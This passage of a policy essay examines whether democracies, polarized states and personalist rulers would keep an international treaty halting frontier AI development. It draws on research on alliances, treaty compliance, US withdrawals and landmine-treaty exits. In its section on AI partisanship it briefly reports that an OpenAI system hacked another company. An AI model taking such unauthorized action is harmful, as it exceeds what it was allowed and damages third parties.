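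The UN result helps separate the possible causes. The executive decides how a country votes in the General Assembly, and legislators can do little about it. If democracies are steadier even there, veto players cannot be the whole explanation, and the overlap between large coalitions probably matters too. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the research, Leeds says the evidence from a hundred years of history does not bear out Tocqueville's worry that democracies are inconsistent.

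Trade was the exception, as it changed under new coalitions in democracies as well as autocracies. According to Mattes, trade is highly salient and has clear winners and losers. A halt would probably have both features, so in this respect it would be much more like trade policy than like a UN vote that few citizens hear about.

The comparison is limited because Leeds and Mattes measured changes in imports between pairs of countries. Imports depend on many private buyers as well as on governments, so they can fall a long way without any country leaving a trade agreement. The exception also shows only that democracies lose their advantage, not that they are worse than autocracies.

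Trade policy can also survive an election. Joe Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy, including the trade war with China, and Mattes attributes this partly to the two parties competing for the same blue-collar voters. A halt could survive elections for the same reason if both parties needed the votes of people worried about AI.

### Why the war evidence looks different

Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to join their allies' wars. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because ending a treaty and failing to fight are different acts. A state that stays in an alliance for forty years, then refuses to send troops in the one war for which its partner needed them, would look reliable in a study of terminations but not in a study of wars. The reverse is true of a state that fights beside its partner and leaves the alliance once the war is over.

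Chiba and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what each researcher counted as a broken promise. In their main analysis, Gartzke and Gleditsch tested whether members of a defence pact joined any war that involved an ally. In a 2003 study, Leeds included only wars in which a treaty's terms called for help, and found that democracies broke their promises less often. Gartzke and Gleditsch also reported an analysis, based on an unfinished update of the treaty data, in which democracies violated their treaties more often. When Leeds and a colleague controlled for other predictors of violation in the same data, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The wartime evidence therefore gives little reason to think that democracies are worse at keeping the promises they actually made.

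### Careful promises

Democracies might keep more of their promises because they promise less. Chiba and colleagues tested this on 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. In about a third of them, the members promised only to consult each other in a crisis. Britain and France made such a promise in 1912. Their military staffs drew up joint plans, but the governments stated that they had not committed themselves to act together. Britain did fight alongside France in 1914, but could have stayed out without breaking the agreement.

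With other factors held at their averages, the chance that an alliance required its members only to consult each other was 20% when none were democracies, 35% when half were and 55% when all were. Democracies also put more conditions on their defence pacts. In the Southeast Asian treaty of the 1950s, the United States limited its military obligations to "communist aggression", so it had no duty to help Pakistan against India.

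Chiba and colleagues attribute this caution to audience costs. Leaders who expect voters to punish a broken promise choose promises they expect to keep. If so, some of the 55% reduction in violations is a selection effect, because democracies had avoided the commitments most likely to fail. The rest could be due to real restraint, but the two are hard to separate because the states with the most to lose from breaking a promise also take the most care over what they sign. Similarly, the United States has been reluctant to sign some human rights treaties that it already complies with, while other governments sign readily and then commit flagrant abuses.

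A demanding promise from a democracy should therefore be unusually informative, because its leaders would have avoided making it if they had expected to break it. This conflicts with Gartzke and Gleditsch's view that governments may sign agreements to bind their successors, though both can be right about different agreements. A treaty that many opposition legislators voted for is better evidence of what the next government will do than one that only the ruling party supported. Foreign negotiators should also look closely at the text, because a democracy that doubted its own commitment to a halt might ask for a duty to consult before exceeding the limit, or for exemptions that its companies could use.

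### Safe surroundings

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, instead attribute the democracies' record to their tendency to cluster in peaceful regions, especially Western Europe, where allies are unlikely to ask for help and promises are therefore easy to keep. Nieman and Gibler modelled type of government and surroundings together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. After accounting for the danger around each alliance, they report that democracies were no more reliable than other states.

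They also reverse part of the usual story by arguing that peace may help to create democracies, because a country without threatening neighbours can keep a smaller army and spread power more widely. *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Gibler and Nieman, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, found that alliances meant to deter an attacker were particularly unreliable, while the reliable ones were mostly in places that were already peaceful. France was a democracy when it abandoned its democratic ally Czechoslovakia in 1938.

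This is a serious problem for the 55% estimate. Leeds and Savun accounted for whether the threat to an alliance's members had fallen since they signed, but not for how dangerous their surroundings were in the first place, so their results cannot rule out Nieman and Gibler's explanation. Peaceful surroundings explain less about UN voting, where every country faces many decisions a year and voting carries little risk even in a dangerous region. Institutions may well make democracies steadier on routine matters but not when the danger is great.

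A halt between the United States and China would begin in a hostile setting. The two could fight over Taiwan, and each would fear that the other might gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. If Nieman and Gibler are right, reducing that fear would do more to preserve the halt than either country's constitution would.

### Easy treaties

States comply with most of their treaties most of the time. In the 1990s, legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that most violations came from ambiguous wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic changes, and that help and discussion would usually work better than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it showed what treaties could achieve.

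They imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75% and then counts its mistakes at concerts. The orchestra makes no more mistakes than a rival with plenty of rehearsal time, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the players may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so a record of good compliance may mean only that the treaties required little.

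Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%, and each would like to keep its own tariff while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other punishes it by suspending cooperation for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

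Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and do not apply directly to AI. Still, a halt would be deep by this definition, and a fixed cap would make it deeper every year. If the largest training runs would otherwise have doubled in size every six months, they would be about a thousand times larger after five years, so a government that stayed below the cap would be giving up far more in the fifth year than in the first.

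The threat of punishment might also fail when the temptation to cheat is greatest. In the trade model, a country that has been cheated can always raise its tariffs in the next period. Under a halt, the other parties could respond to a violation by resuming development, which should deter anyone who hopes for a modest commercial lead. That threat would deter a violator much less if it expected to build a system so powerful that nobody could catch up or retaliate. The halt would then depend heavily on inspectors finding a violation early.

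### Promises about money

Alliances are unusual treaties. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement is closer to a ban, because governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, such as interest on foreign debt. Governments choose when to accept the obligation, but it is then binding and permanent. Keeping it can hurt, because a country short of foreign currency has good reason to ration what it has.

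In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) found that governments were more likely to comply if their neighbours did and if they had a reputation for respecting the rule of law at home. The IMF seldom punished violations. She thinks markets did most of the enforcing, since investors and traders could take their business to a country with a better reputation. Her companion article, *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), likewise found that violations were more likely where many other countries were breaking the rules.

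The result about the rule of law should not be counted as evidence that elections make governments keep their agreements, because a country can hold free elections and have weak courts. Singapore comes close to the opposite case, with courts that investors trust and one party that has governed since independence. If dependable courts are what matter, a country's Polity score only roughly predicts whether it will keep an agreement. When Simmons wrote, scholars had already suggested that liberal democracies complied better with international law, but she noted that nobody had tested the idea rigorously.

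Selection is a problem here as well. Countries that expect to have enough foreign currency are more likely both to accept Article VIII and to comply with it. Researchers can adjust for causes they can measure, but not for a government's private determination to keep its markets open. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, warned that ordinary statistical methods will therefore misjudge the treaty's effect, and developed a method to separate that effect from the reasons for signing.

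Markets would probably not enforce a halt as they enforce Article VIII. A government that breaks Article VIII frightens investors, but one that quietly let its companies resume frontier development might attract them. Neighbours' behaviour is more likely to influence compliance with a halt, but mostly for the worse. Only two parties are indispensable, so a single violation would be enough to make non-compliance widespread.

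### A promise to abstain

The best-known evidence that democracies keep their security commitments leaves out pure nonaggression pacts, the security treaties most like a halt. Members of these pacts promise only not to attack each other, and states in a halt would likewise promise to keep refraining from something, whereas allies promise to act in an emergency. Leeds and Savun excluded the pacts because they require no active coordination and probably end for different reasons. Chiba and colleagues excluded them too.

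Simmons points out that administrative weakness is a less important cause of violations when a government only has to refrain from something. But a halt would also require inspectors, chip registers and regular dealings with a rival. Leeds and Savun ranked alliances on a three-level scale by how much peacetime coordination they required, and each step up roughly doubled the risk of violation. They had expected the opposite and had no clear explanation. Perhaps ambitious agreements collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out, as a plan for full military integration between Syria and Libya did soon after 1980.

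Countries in a halt would also be tempted every day to train a larger model. Many alliances, by contrast, last for years without a war that calls for help, so their members are counted as reliable without having been tested. Democracies' good record of staying in alliances therefore probably overstates how well they would keep a halt, though the same is true of any autocracy whose alliances went untested.

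Audience costs may be lower for a promise to abstain. Voters whose government abandons an ally see news of a war and of foreigners asking for help, but if it permits a forbidden training run, nobody has obviously been abandoned, and voters may hear mainly about new medicines and jobs. A public that feared AI could react very differently. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes the common theory that agreements work by mobilizing citizens who want their government to comply. Following the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, it adds that those who stand to lose also matter. Under a halt, they would include the AI companies.

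How deep a halt is also depends on what a leader believes. A president who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone sees little loss in staying in, as long as other countries do the same. A successor who thinks the danger is exaggerated would see the country giving up growth, medical progress and military strength every year for no good reason. Congress, the courts and the civil service would then be holding back a president with a much stronger motive to leave, even though the treaty hadn't changed. Alliances have this problem to a lesser degree, because successive leaders can usually see the same foreign army.

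## Polarization and democracies that leave agreements openly

Much of the evidence that democracies keep their alliances comes from before 2004, when the two main American parties were closer together than they are now. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, thinks the restraints behind that record have since weakened. In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), she argues that extreme polarization, meaning wide distance and hostility between a country's main parties, deprives democracies of three advantages in foreign affairs: steady policy, believable signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. If she is right, the older evidence overstates how well the United States would keep a halt.

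### From partisan voters to unilateral presidents

Polarization is ideological when parties want increasingly different policies, and affective when people like their own party and dislike the other party and its supporters. Both kinds have grown substantially in the United States over the past thirty years, according to Myrick's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), an interview about her book.

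Her argument starts with voters, whom she surveyed before the 2024 election. She asked 4,000 Americans to react to hypothetical crises with a foreign adversary, half of them imagining Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People, especially strong partisans, tended to approve of a policy when their own party's president pursued it and disapprove of the same policy when the other party's president did.

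Such voters let a leader break a promise with little electoral risk. Suppose a president won by 52% to 48%. If breaking the promise would keep one in ten of the president's supporters at home at the next election, the 52% would shrink to about 47%, and the other side would win. If it would keep only one in fifty at home, the 52% would shrink to about 51%, and the president would still win.

A polarized Congress is also less able to check a president. Myrick adds that presidents who cannot find a two-thirds majority in the Senate increasingly use executive agreements or non-binding political commitments instead of treaties. These don't need the other party's support, but a successor can drop them more easily and may gain by doing so. Summarizing her views, Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct* describes politicians who mobilize their own base and no longer aim at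 the median voter, which removes a main reason for rival candidates to adopt similar policies.

Polarization could do a lot of damage to a halt because it affects several steps toward withdrawal at once. In the invented example, a halt had about a 65% chance of surviving five presidential elections. If polarization raises the chance that a leader with a different supporting coalition wants to leave from one in three to two in three, and the chance that a leader who wants to leave does so from one in two to three in four, the halt's chance of surviving falls to 24%. Neither change looks extreme for a policy identified with one party.

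Myrick acknowledges that no single piece of evidence is conclusive. Her American experiment was about crises, and voters might judge a broken treaty differently. She also points out that the United States is less polarized over foreign policy than many other democracies, including South Korea, Israel and Taiwan. Taiwan's polarization matters for a halt because of its chip industry.

Myrick's *Partisan polarization and international politics* (2021), the dissertation behind the book, gives some reason to doubt that a common danger such as superintelligence would bring the parties together. She examined congressional speeches, old opinion polls and a survey experiment about a rival power, and found little sign that external threats reduce polarization. How Americans responded to a threat depended on how divided they already were. The threats she studied were foreign states, though, and AI might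 not divide people along the same lines.

### What Britons and Chinese people made of it

Before a halt could begin, other governments would have to decide that an American commitment to it was worth having. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, tested whether thinking about polarization makes people in an allied country trust the United States less. In October 2018 she surveyed about 2,000 British adults online. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy on issues such as guns and taxes. Another read that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party, and a control group read neither text. Everyone then rated six statements on a seven-point scale. Two were about existing American commitments, two about future partnerships with the United States, and two about its global leadership.

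Reading about policy disagreement among Americans lowered Britons' support for future agreements with the United States by 0.18 points and their belief in its future reliability by 0.22 points. It also made them about 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about Americans' dislike of each other had no statistically significant effect. Myrick concludes that Britons worried more about American policy changing with each new president than about Americans hating each other.

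She also concludes that polarization harms future partnerships more than existing commitments, which would be a problem for a treaty that has not yet been signed. The evidence for this difference is weak. Belief that the United States would defend Britain fell by 0.13 points, compared with 0.18 for future agreements. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two effects differed.

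The experiment measured public opinion in one close ally during Trump's first term. An earlier summary of the project, *Featured Graduate Student Research*, mentions a similar experiment with 150 Members of Parliament, but the published article omits it and leaves politicians to future research. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* reports a more recent finding by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin that polarization among the American public lowers foreign trust whichever party holds the White House or Congress, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Trump.

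China's reaction would matter more to a halt than Britain's. Many American officials have warned that polarization emboldens rivals. Myrick and Wang tested this in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* with 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half of them read four screens about American polarization, including the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The material was adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. All the participants then said how assertive China should be towards the United States in the next few years.

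The two groups gave almost identical answers. The text also did not significantly change whether people expected the United States to become weaker, less active in the world or more assertive towards China. Its readers were as confident in their predictions as the control group, at 75 to 80 out of 100. They had taken in the message, because they were less likely to think that the two American parties agree.

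Myrick and Wang also looked at how eight rival governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, behaved after January 6. These governments became slightly more hostile to the United States than to other countries, mostly by mocking its democracy, and the effect was gone within two weeks.

This is some reassurance that a divided America would not tempt China into aggression, but it is little evidence about whether China would trust an American promise, since nobody asked the respondents about that. The sample was probably more urban and educated than the population. Chinese officials, rather than ordinary citizens, would negotiate the treaty, and they would know which agreements the United States had already left.

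### Three agreements the United States left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the closest of the three to a halt. Two rivals agreed, with no end date, to restrict defences against nuclear missiles, a technology that each could have developed further. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The treaty survived three changes of party in the White House, and in the 1980s Congress refused to fund tests that relied on the Reagan administration's looser reading of it. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Members of the House of Representatives sued because Congress had not approved the exit, but a judge dismissed the case.

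The 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear program had a weaker start. The Obama administration treated it as a nonbinding political commitment and never asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Myrick says that many people in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement. Then, as the Republican presidential primary approached, attacking the talks became politically useful. Senator Tom Cotton and 46 colleagues wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. It had no notice period, and within 180 days the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

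The Paris Agreement on climate change is legally binding in part, but countries set their own emissions targets. Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote. Members could not give notice in the first three years, and then had to wait another year, so the withdrawal Trump announced in June 2017 did not take effect until November 2020. Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left for the second time a year later.

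| Agreement | US legal form | Who decided to leave | Time to exit | US membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | President Bush | 6 months from notice | 1972–2002 |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | President Trump | None required | 2015–2018 |
| Paris, first time | Executive agreement | President Trump | 41 months from announcement, 12 from notice | 2016–2020 |
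| Paris, second time | Executive agreement | President Trump | 12 months from notice | 2021–2026 |

The president could withdraw from every one of these agreements without Congress, whatever its legal form. The ABM Treaty lasted much longer than the others, but this may have been due more to its broad support, with 88 senators voting for it, than to the requirement for Senate consent. Myrick's account fits the Iran and Paris agreements well. Most Democrats wanted to stay in both and most Republicans did not, so whether the United States stayed depended largely on which party held the White House.

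The ABM exit is a more mixed case. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and politicians in both parties had begun to worry about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. In 1999 the Senate passed a national missile defence bill by 97 votes to 3. President Clinton, a Democrat, had tried to negotiate changes to the treaty with Russia, whereas Bush was willing to leave it. The new threat created pressure for change under either party, but the United States probably left because Bush replaced Clinton.

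Legal form mattered more for rejoining agreements than for leaving them. Biden needed only a signature to rejoin the Paris Agreement, and the United States was formally outside it for 107 days the first time. Restoring a treaty like the ABM Treaty would probably require 67 senators and a willing partner. Even an informal deal can be hard to revive once the other side has stopped complying. Iran began to exceed the limits on its nuclear program in 2019, about a year after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, and Biden's attempts to restore it failed. This problem would be worse for a halt on frontier AI, because a system built during a four-year absence would still exist afterwards.

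A long notice period did not keep the United States working toward the Paris Agreement's aims either. While the country was still a member, the Trump administration repealed Obama's main rule on carbon emissions from power plants. The repeal probably broke no binding obligation. Under a halt, a president waiting out a notice period could similarly stop looking for violations, and the other parties would need their own inspectors to find out.

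### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO), and it left both in January 2026. He had also given the WHO notice of withdrawal in 2020, but Biden cancelled it before it took effect. In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. The United States had already left UNESCO once under Trump and rejoined under Biden.

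In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies. One was the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had consented to and under which countries later negotiated the Paris Agreement. Senate consent again gave Congress no practical way to keep the country in.

These exits are good evidence that a change of party can now reverse a commitment twice within a decade, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. The United States stayed in most of its treaties, and staying gets less news coverage than leaving. Membership in the WHO and UNESCO also requires much less of the country than a halt would, and most voters would hardly notice whether it stayed or left. A president might be more careful about an exit that could restart an arms race with China, although Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia despite the high stakes.

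### Five democracies bring back landmines

Some democracies leave agreements because their main parties agree that they should. In March 2025, ministers from Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel landmines. Finland followed in April. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect in February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

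The votes show wide support:

- **Lithuania:** 107 members voted to leave and none voted against, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2025). Three abstained, and several others were present but did not vote. Some of the reluctant members belonged to Nemunas Dawn, a party in the governing coalition.
- **Latvia:** the vote was 66 to 14. All the opponents came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, as The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports.
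- **Estonia:** 81 of the 101 members of parliament supported leaving, reports Sytas (2025), in *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*.

Finland's and Poland's parliaments also approved withdrawal by large majorities. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the process in all five countries "formal, but rushed", so the majorities may partly reflect how little time opponents had.

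The exits would probably have happened even without turnover in government. Poland changed its government in December 2023 and Lithuania a year later, but in both countries the main party that lost office supported leaving. The consensus in Poland is especially strong evidence because its parties are bitterly divided over much else.

The changed threat is a better explanation. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used landmines extensively in Ukraine. The chair of the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee argued that leaving would give the armed forces "room for manoeuvre" (Saeima, *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, defended his country's exit by pointing to its 1,300-kilometre border with an aggressive neighbour (The Kyiv Independent, *Finland votes to withdraw from landmine treaty, citing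 Russian threat*). But the threat did not make leaving inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

The change of government in the United States may also have contributed to the five other countries' exits, by making their governments feel less safe. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, three years before the announcement. But in early 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, the United States had newly suggested that it might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies.

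Restraints on a leader do little to prevent this kind of exit, because the legislators who might have blocked it want it too. If Americans became convinced that China was secretly training a model above the limit, a less polarized Congress would not keep the United States in the halt, and might leave faster because fewer people would argue for patience.

The treaty's rules gave other countries some warning, because members must give six months' notice before leaving. A member that is at war when the six months end cannot leave until the war is over. Finland and Poland had also each destroyed about a million stockpiled mines, so they would have to make or buy new ones. A country that left an AI halt with its chips intact would be ready to resume development much sooner.

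The United States never joined the landmine ban, and its policy has changed repeatedly with the party in power. Biden restricted where American forces could use mines, but in 2024 he made an exception to his policy and supplied mines to Ukraine in response to the war. Abramson reports that the next administration's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the restrictions in December 2025.

### Is AI restraint a partisan issue?

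The United States has already reversed its AI policy once. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. That threshold is a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and developers could legally cross it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

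Trump could revoke the executive order without a vote or notice period, because such orders last only as long as the president wants them to. Congress had not turned the rules into law. A bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The reversal is therefore weak evidence about a treaty, which foreign governments would defend. It is better evidence about enforcement, since many of the rules implementing a halt could also depend on presidential orders and appointments.

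By September 2026 the leaders of the two parties disagreed about limiting AI. Trump dismissed efforts to limit it as a "conspiracy", and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. Democrats were pressing for stronger action. But ABC News found exceptions. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was investigating OpenAI after one of its systems hacked another company, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was due to speak at the same AI conference as Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump.

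Trump was open to some kinds of restraint. Later that month, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Reactions to Dario Amodei's proposals were similarly hard to sort by party. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an outline for a federal law at the end of November. The law would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

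David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, while firms making many small custom models could not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

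Critics who want more regulation had raised a related suspicion in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. People on both sides distrusted the companies' motives but drew opposite conclusions about regulation.

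None of these people was debating a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both parties have strong reasons to find that argument attractive. Myrick lists technological competition with rival powers among the few foreign policy issues on which Congress still largely agrees, and both Biden and Trump made it a priority.

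For now, AI restraint divides the parties' leaders more than their voters. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But the Iran deal suggests that bipartisan support before a treaty may not last once it is signed. The deal's supporters also expected help from the other party, until a presidential primary gave candidates an incentive to oppose it. If a Democratic president signed a halt, Republican candidates would have the same incentive to promise to leave it.

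A halt signed by a Republican president might have better prospects. Most Republicans supported Trump's war with Iran in 2026 even though it fit poorly with his promises, and Myrick takes this as a sign that party loyalty outweighs ideology. They might accept a halt from him for the same reason. Her experiment implies that some Democrats would then turn against the halt. But their party has been asking for more restraint, so its leaders would find it awkward to campaign on withdrawing from it.

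## Commitments that depend on one ruler

When one person decides everything, hardly anyone at home can make that ruler keep a promise. Such personalist rulers have also been more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. However, an autocrat who signed a halt would face no opposition party that could win office by promising to leave it, which is the main danger in the American case. Some political scientists see other advantages in governments that answer to few people at home, and these should be greatest under personalist rulers.

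### The case for a strong ruler

Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, and Saddam Hussein was president of Iraq for almost 24. Either was in power long enough to keep a twenty-year halt from start to finish. A ruler who expects to still be in power fifteen years into a halt also has a personal reason to care what the world will be like then.

Autocrats can also make agreements more easily. Garriga (2009) explains this using the win-set, the range of agreements a government could accept. Each additional person whose consent a leader needs narrows that range, so two autocracies should be more likely than other pairs of states to find a treaty both can sign. This flexibility would stay useful during a halt, because the limit on training runs would have to fall as methods improved. A personalist ruler could accept a lower limit within a day, while a president might first need Congress to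 pass a law.

Kudo (2025), in *A Forgotten Tie Between Democracies and Nondemocracies in Asymmetric Cooperation*, argues that less accountable institutions can help when states must give up some autonomy to their partners. A halt would require giving up a good deal of autonomy, since foreign inspectors would visit data centres and help decide which training runs could go ahead. In a democracy, candidates could campaign against the inspectors. But the argument fits a halt imperfectly, because partners in asymmetric cooperation contribute different things, whereas both sides of a halt would have to provide access and a believable promise.

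A ruler who sincerely wanted the halt could also be harsher with the AI industry. A company that trained a forbidden model could lose its chips and licence within a day, so lax enforcement should be less of a problem.

But a ruler who can quickly accept a lower limit can abandon it just as quickly. Garriga's argument is about signing treaties, and a treaty that is easy to sign is weak evidence of what the government will do later. A ruler's control over firms doesn't guarantee that the halt will last either. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) mentions that rulers who decide alone may be more open to special interests. A company that wanted the halt to end would have to persuade only the ruler or a relative the ruler trusts.

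### Who can punish an autocrat

Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, argued in 2008 that party bosses and generals, like voters, can impose audience costs, which means punishing a leader for breaking a commitment. They must be able to act together against the leader, and they must think worse of a leader who backs down. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader could fall.

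Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because one who moves alone may end up in prison. Much depends on who controls the secret police. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first made sure of the KGB's support, and Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Nobody could have organized a similar removal of Stalin, who used the secret police to arrest and kill his colleagues. Officials under a personalist ruler also tend to owe their careers to that person, so they have reason to fear the ruler's fall even when the ruler governs badly.

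Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If foreign governments think a leader would suffer for backing down, they should be less likely to answer that leader's threats with force. Allowing for other differences, the chance that the target responded with force was about 27% when the threat came from a democracy, a party-based autocracy or a monarchy in which the royal family rules together. It was about 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes. Earlier researchers had put all autocracies in one group, so the personalist ones made the others look less believable than they were. The estimates are rough. The gap between democracies and personalist regimes is probably not due to chance, but the smaller gap between democracies and military regimes easily could be.

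A threat made in a crisis is very different from a promise to refrain from something for decades. Insiders can all see whether a leader carries out a public threat. But if a government secretly broke a halt, its senior party members or generals might know about the program and approve of it, and their power to remove the leader would then not protect the agreement. That power would be more useful against an open withdrawal that they thought reckless.

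### Punishing a leader instead of a country

Foreign governments can also try to get a leader's own people to punish the leader for breaking a promise. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, McGillivray and Smith model this with two states playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Each state chooses how far to cooperate, and neither sees the other's behaviour perfectly. If one state catches the other's leader cheating, it refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves office. McGillivray and Smith argue that voters can therefore gain by replacing a leader who broke a promise.

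Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 points to a country's citizens and that they would lose 2 points by replacing their leader. Once foreigners have stopped cooperating, the citizens gain 8 points by choosing someone else. A leader who foresees this has a strong reason not to cheat, so other states can safely make deeper agreements with that leader. Now suppose that replacing the leader would take an uprising and leave the citizens 50 points worse off. They would keep the ruler and go without cooperation, so the threat of losing it would not deter the ruler from cheating.

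The punishment is also harder to keep up against a ruler who is hard to remove, because the punishing state also goes without the benefits of cooperation, perhaps for decades. Under a halt, it could not respond by resuming its own AI development without bringing back the danger the halt was meant to prevent, so it would have to withhold something else, such as trade or investment. A ruler who hears that relations will improve only after a change of leader may also conclude that foreigners want a coup.

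Economic pressure can still work on personalist rulers. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) cites research by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright in which sanctions destabilized personalist dictators more than party or military rulers. Personalist rulers often depend on money from abroad to pay their supporters, and they struggle to replace it when sanctions cut it off. But Way and Weeks suspect a selection effect, because other autocrats may risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home.

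Elected leaders can also be hard to threaten with defeat at the polls. A second-term American president can't run again, so voters could punish only the president's party.

### Bad news and succession

A ruler can't keep a promise without knowing what is happening. Blattman and colleagues describe a "dictator's dilemma", in which people who fear punishment keep quiet about things the dictator needs to know. The problem is likely to be worse when the ruler decides alone or with a few friends, or has chosen subordinates for loyalty over competence.

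Under a halt, an official who discovered that a general the ruler favoured was hiding chips might not report it. The ruler could then break the agreement without knowing. An intelligence chief who knew that the ruler suspected the Americans of cheating could also win favour by falsely confirming the suspicion, and the ruler might leave a halt that everyone else was keeping.

Blattman and colleagues studied whether personalist rule slows economic growth. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies where institutions limited the ruler, and 1.37% in personalist ones. The pattern held when they adjusted for countries' earlier growth and classified governments in other ways. Where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference. They attribute the gap to some mixture of low private investment, poor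 public services and conflict, so it is not direct evidence of bad advice. But it suggests that concentrating power in one person does more economic harm than the absence of free elections.

Personalist rulers may also plan less far ahead than their long careers suggest. Gaddafi ruled for 42 years, but he could not have counted on that in advance. A ruler who might face a coup next year has little reason to give up a useful technology to be safer in twenty years. Blattman and colleagues mention short time horizons as one reason such rulers seize private property.

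Sooner or later the ruler dies or loses power. A ruling party can have an accepted way to choose the next leader, but a personalist ruler may avoid naming an heir, because an heir is also a possible rival. Nathan Jensen and his co-authors report in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2014) that many political risk insurers said their models had to account for whether a personalist regime had a successor.

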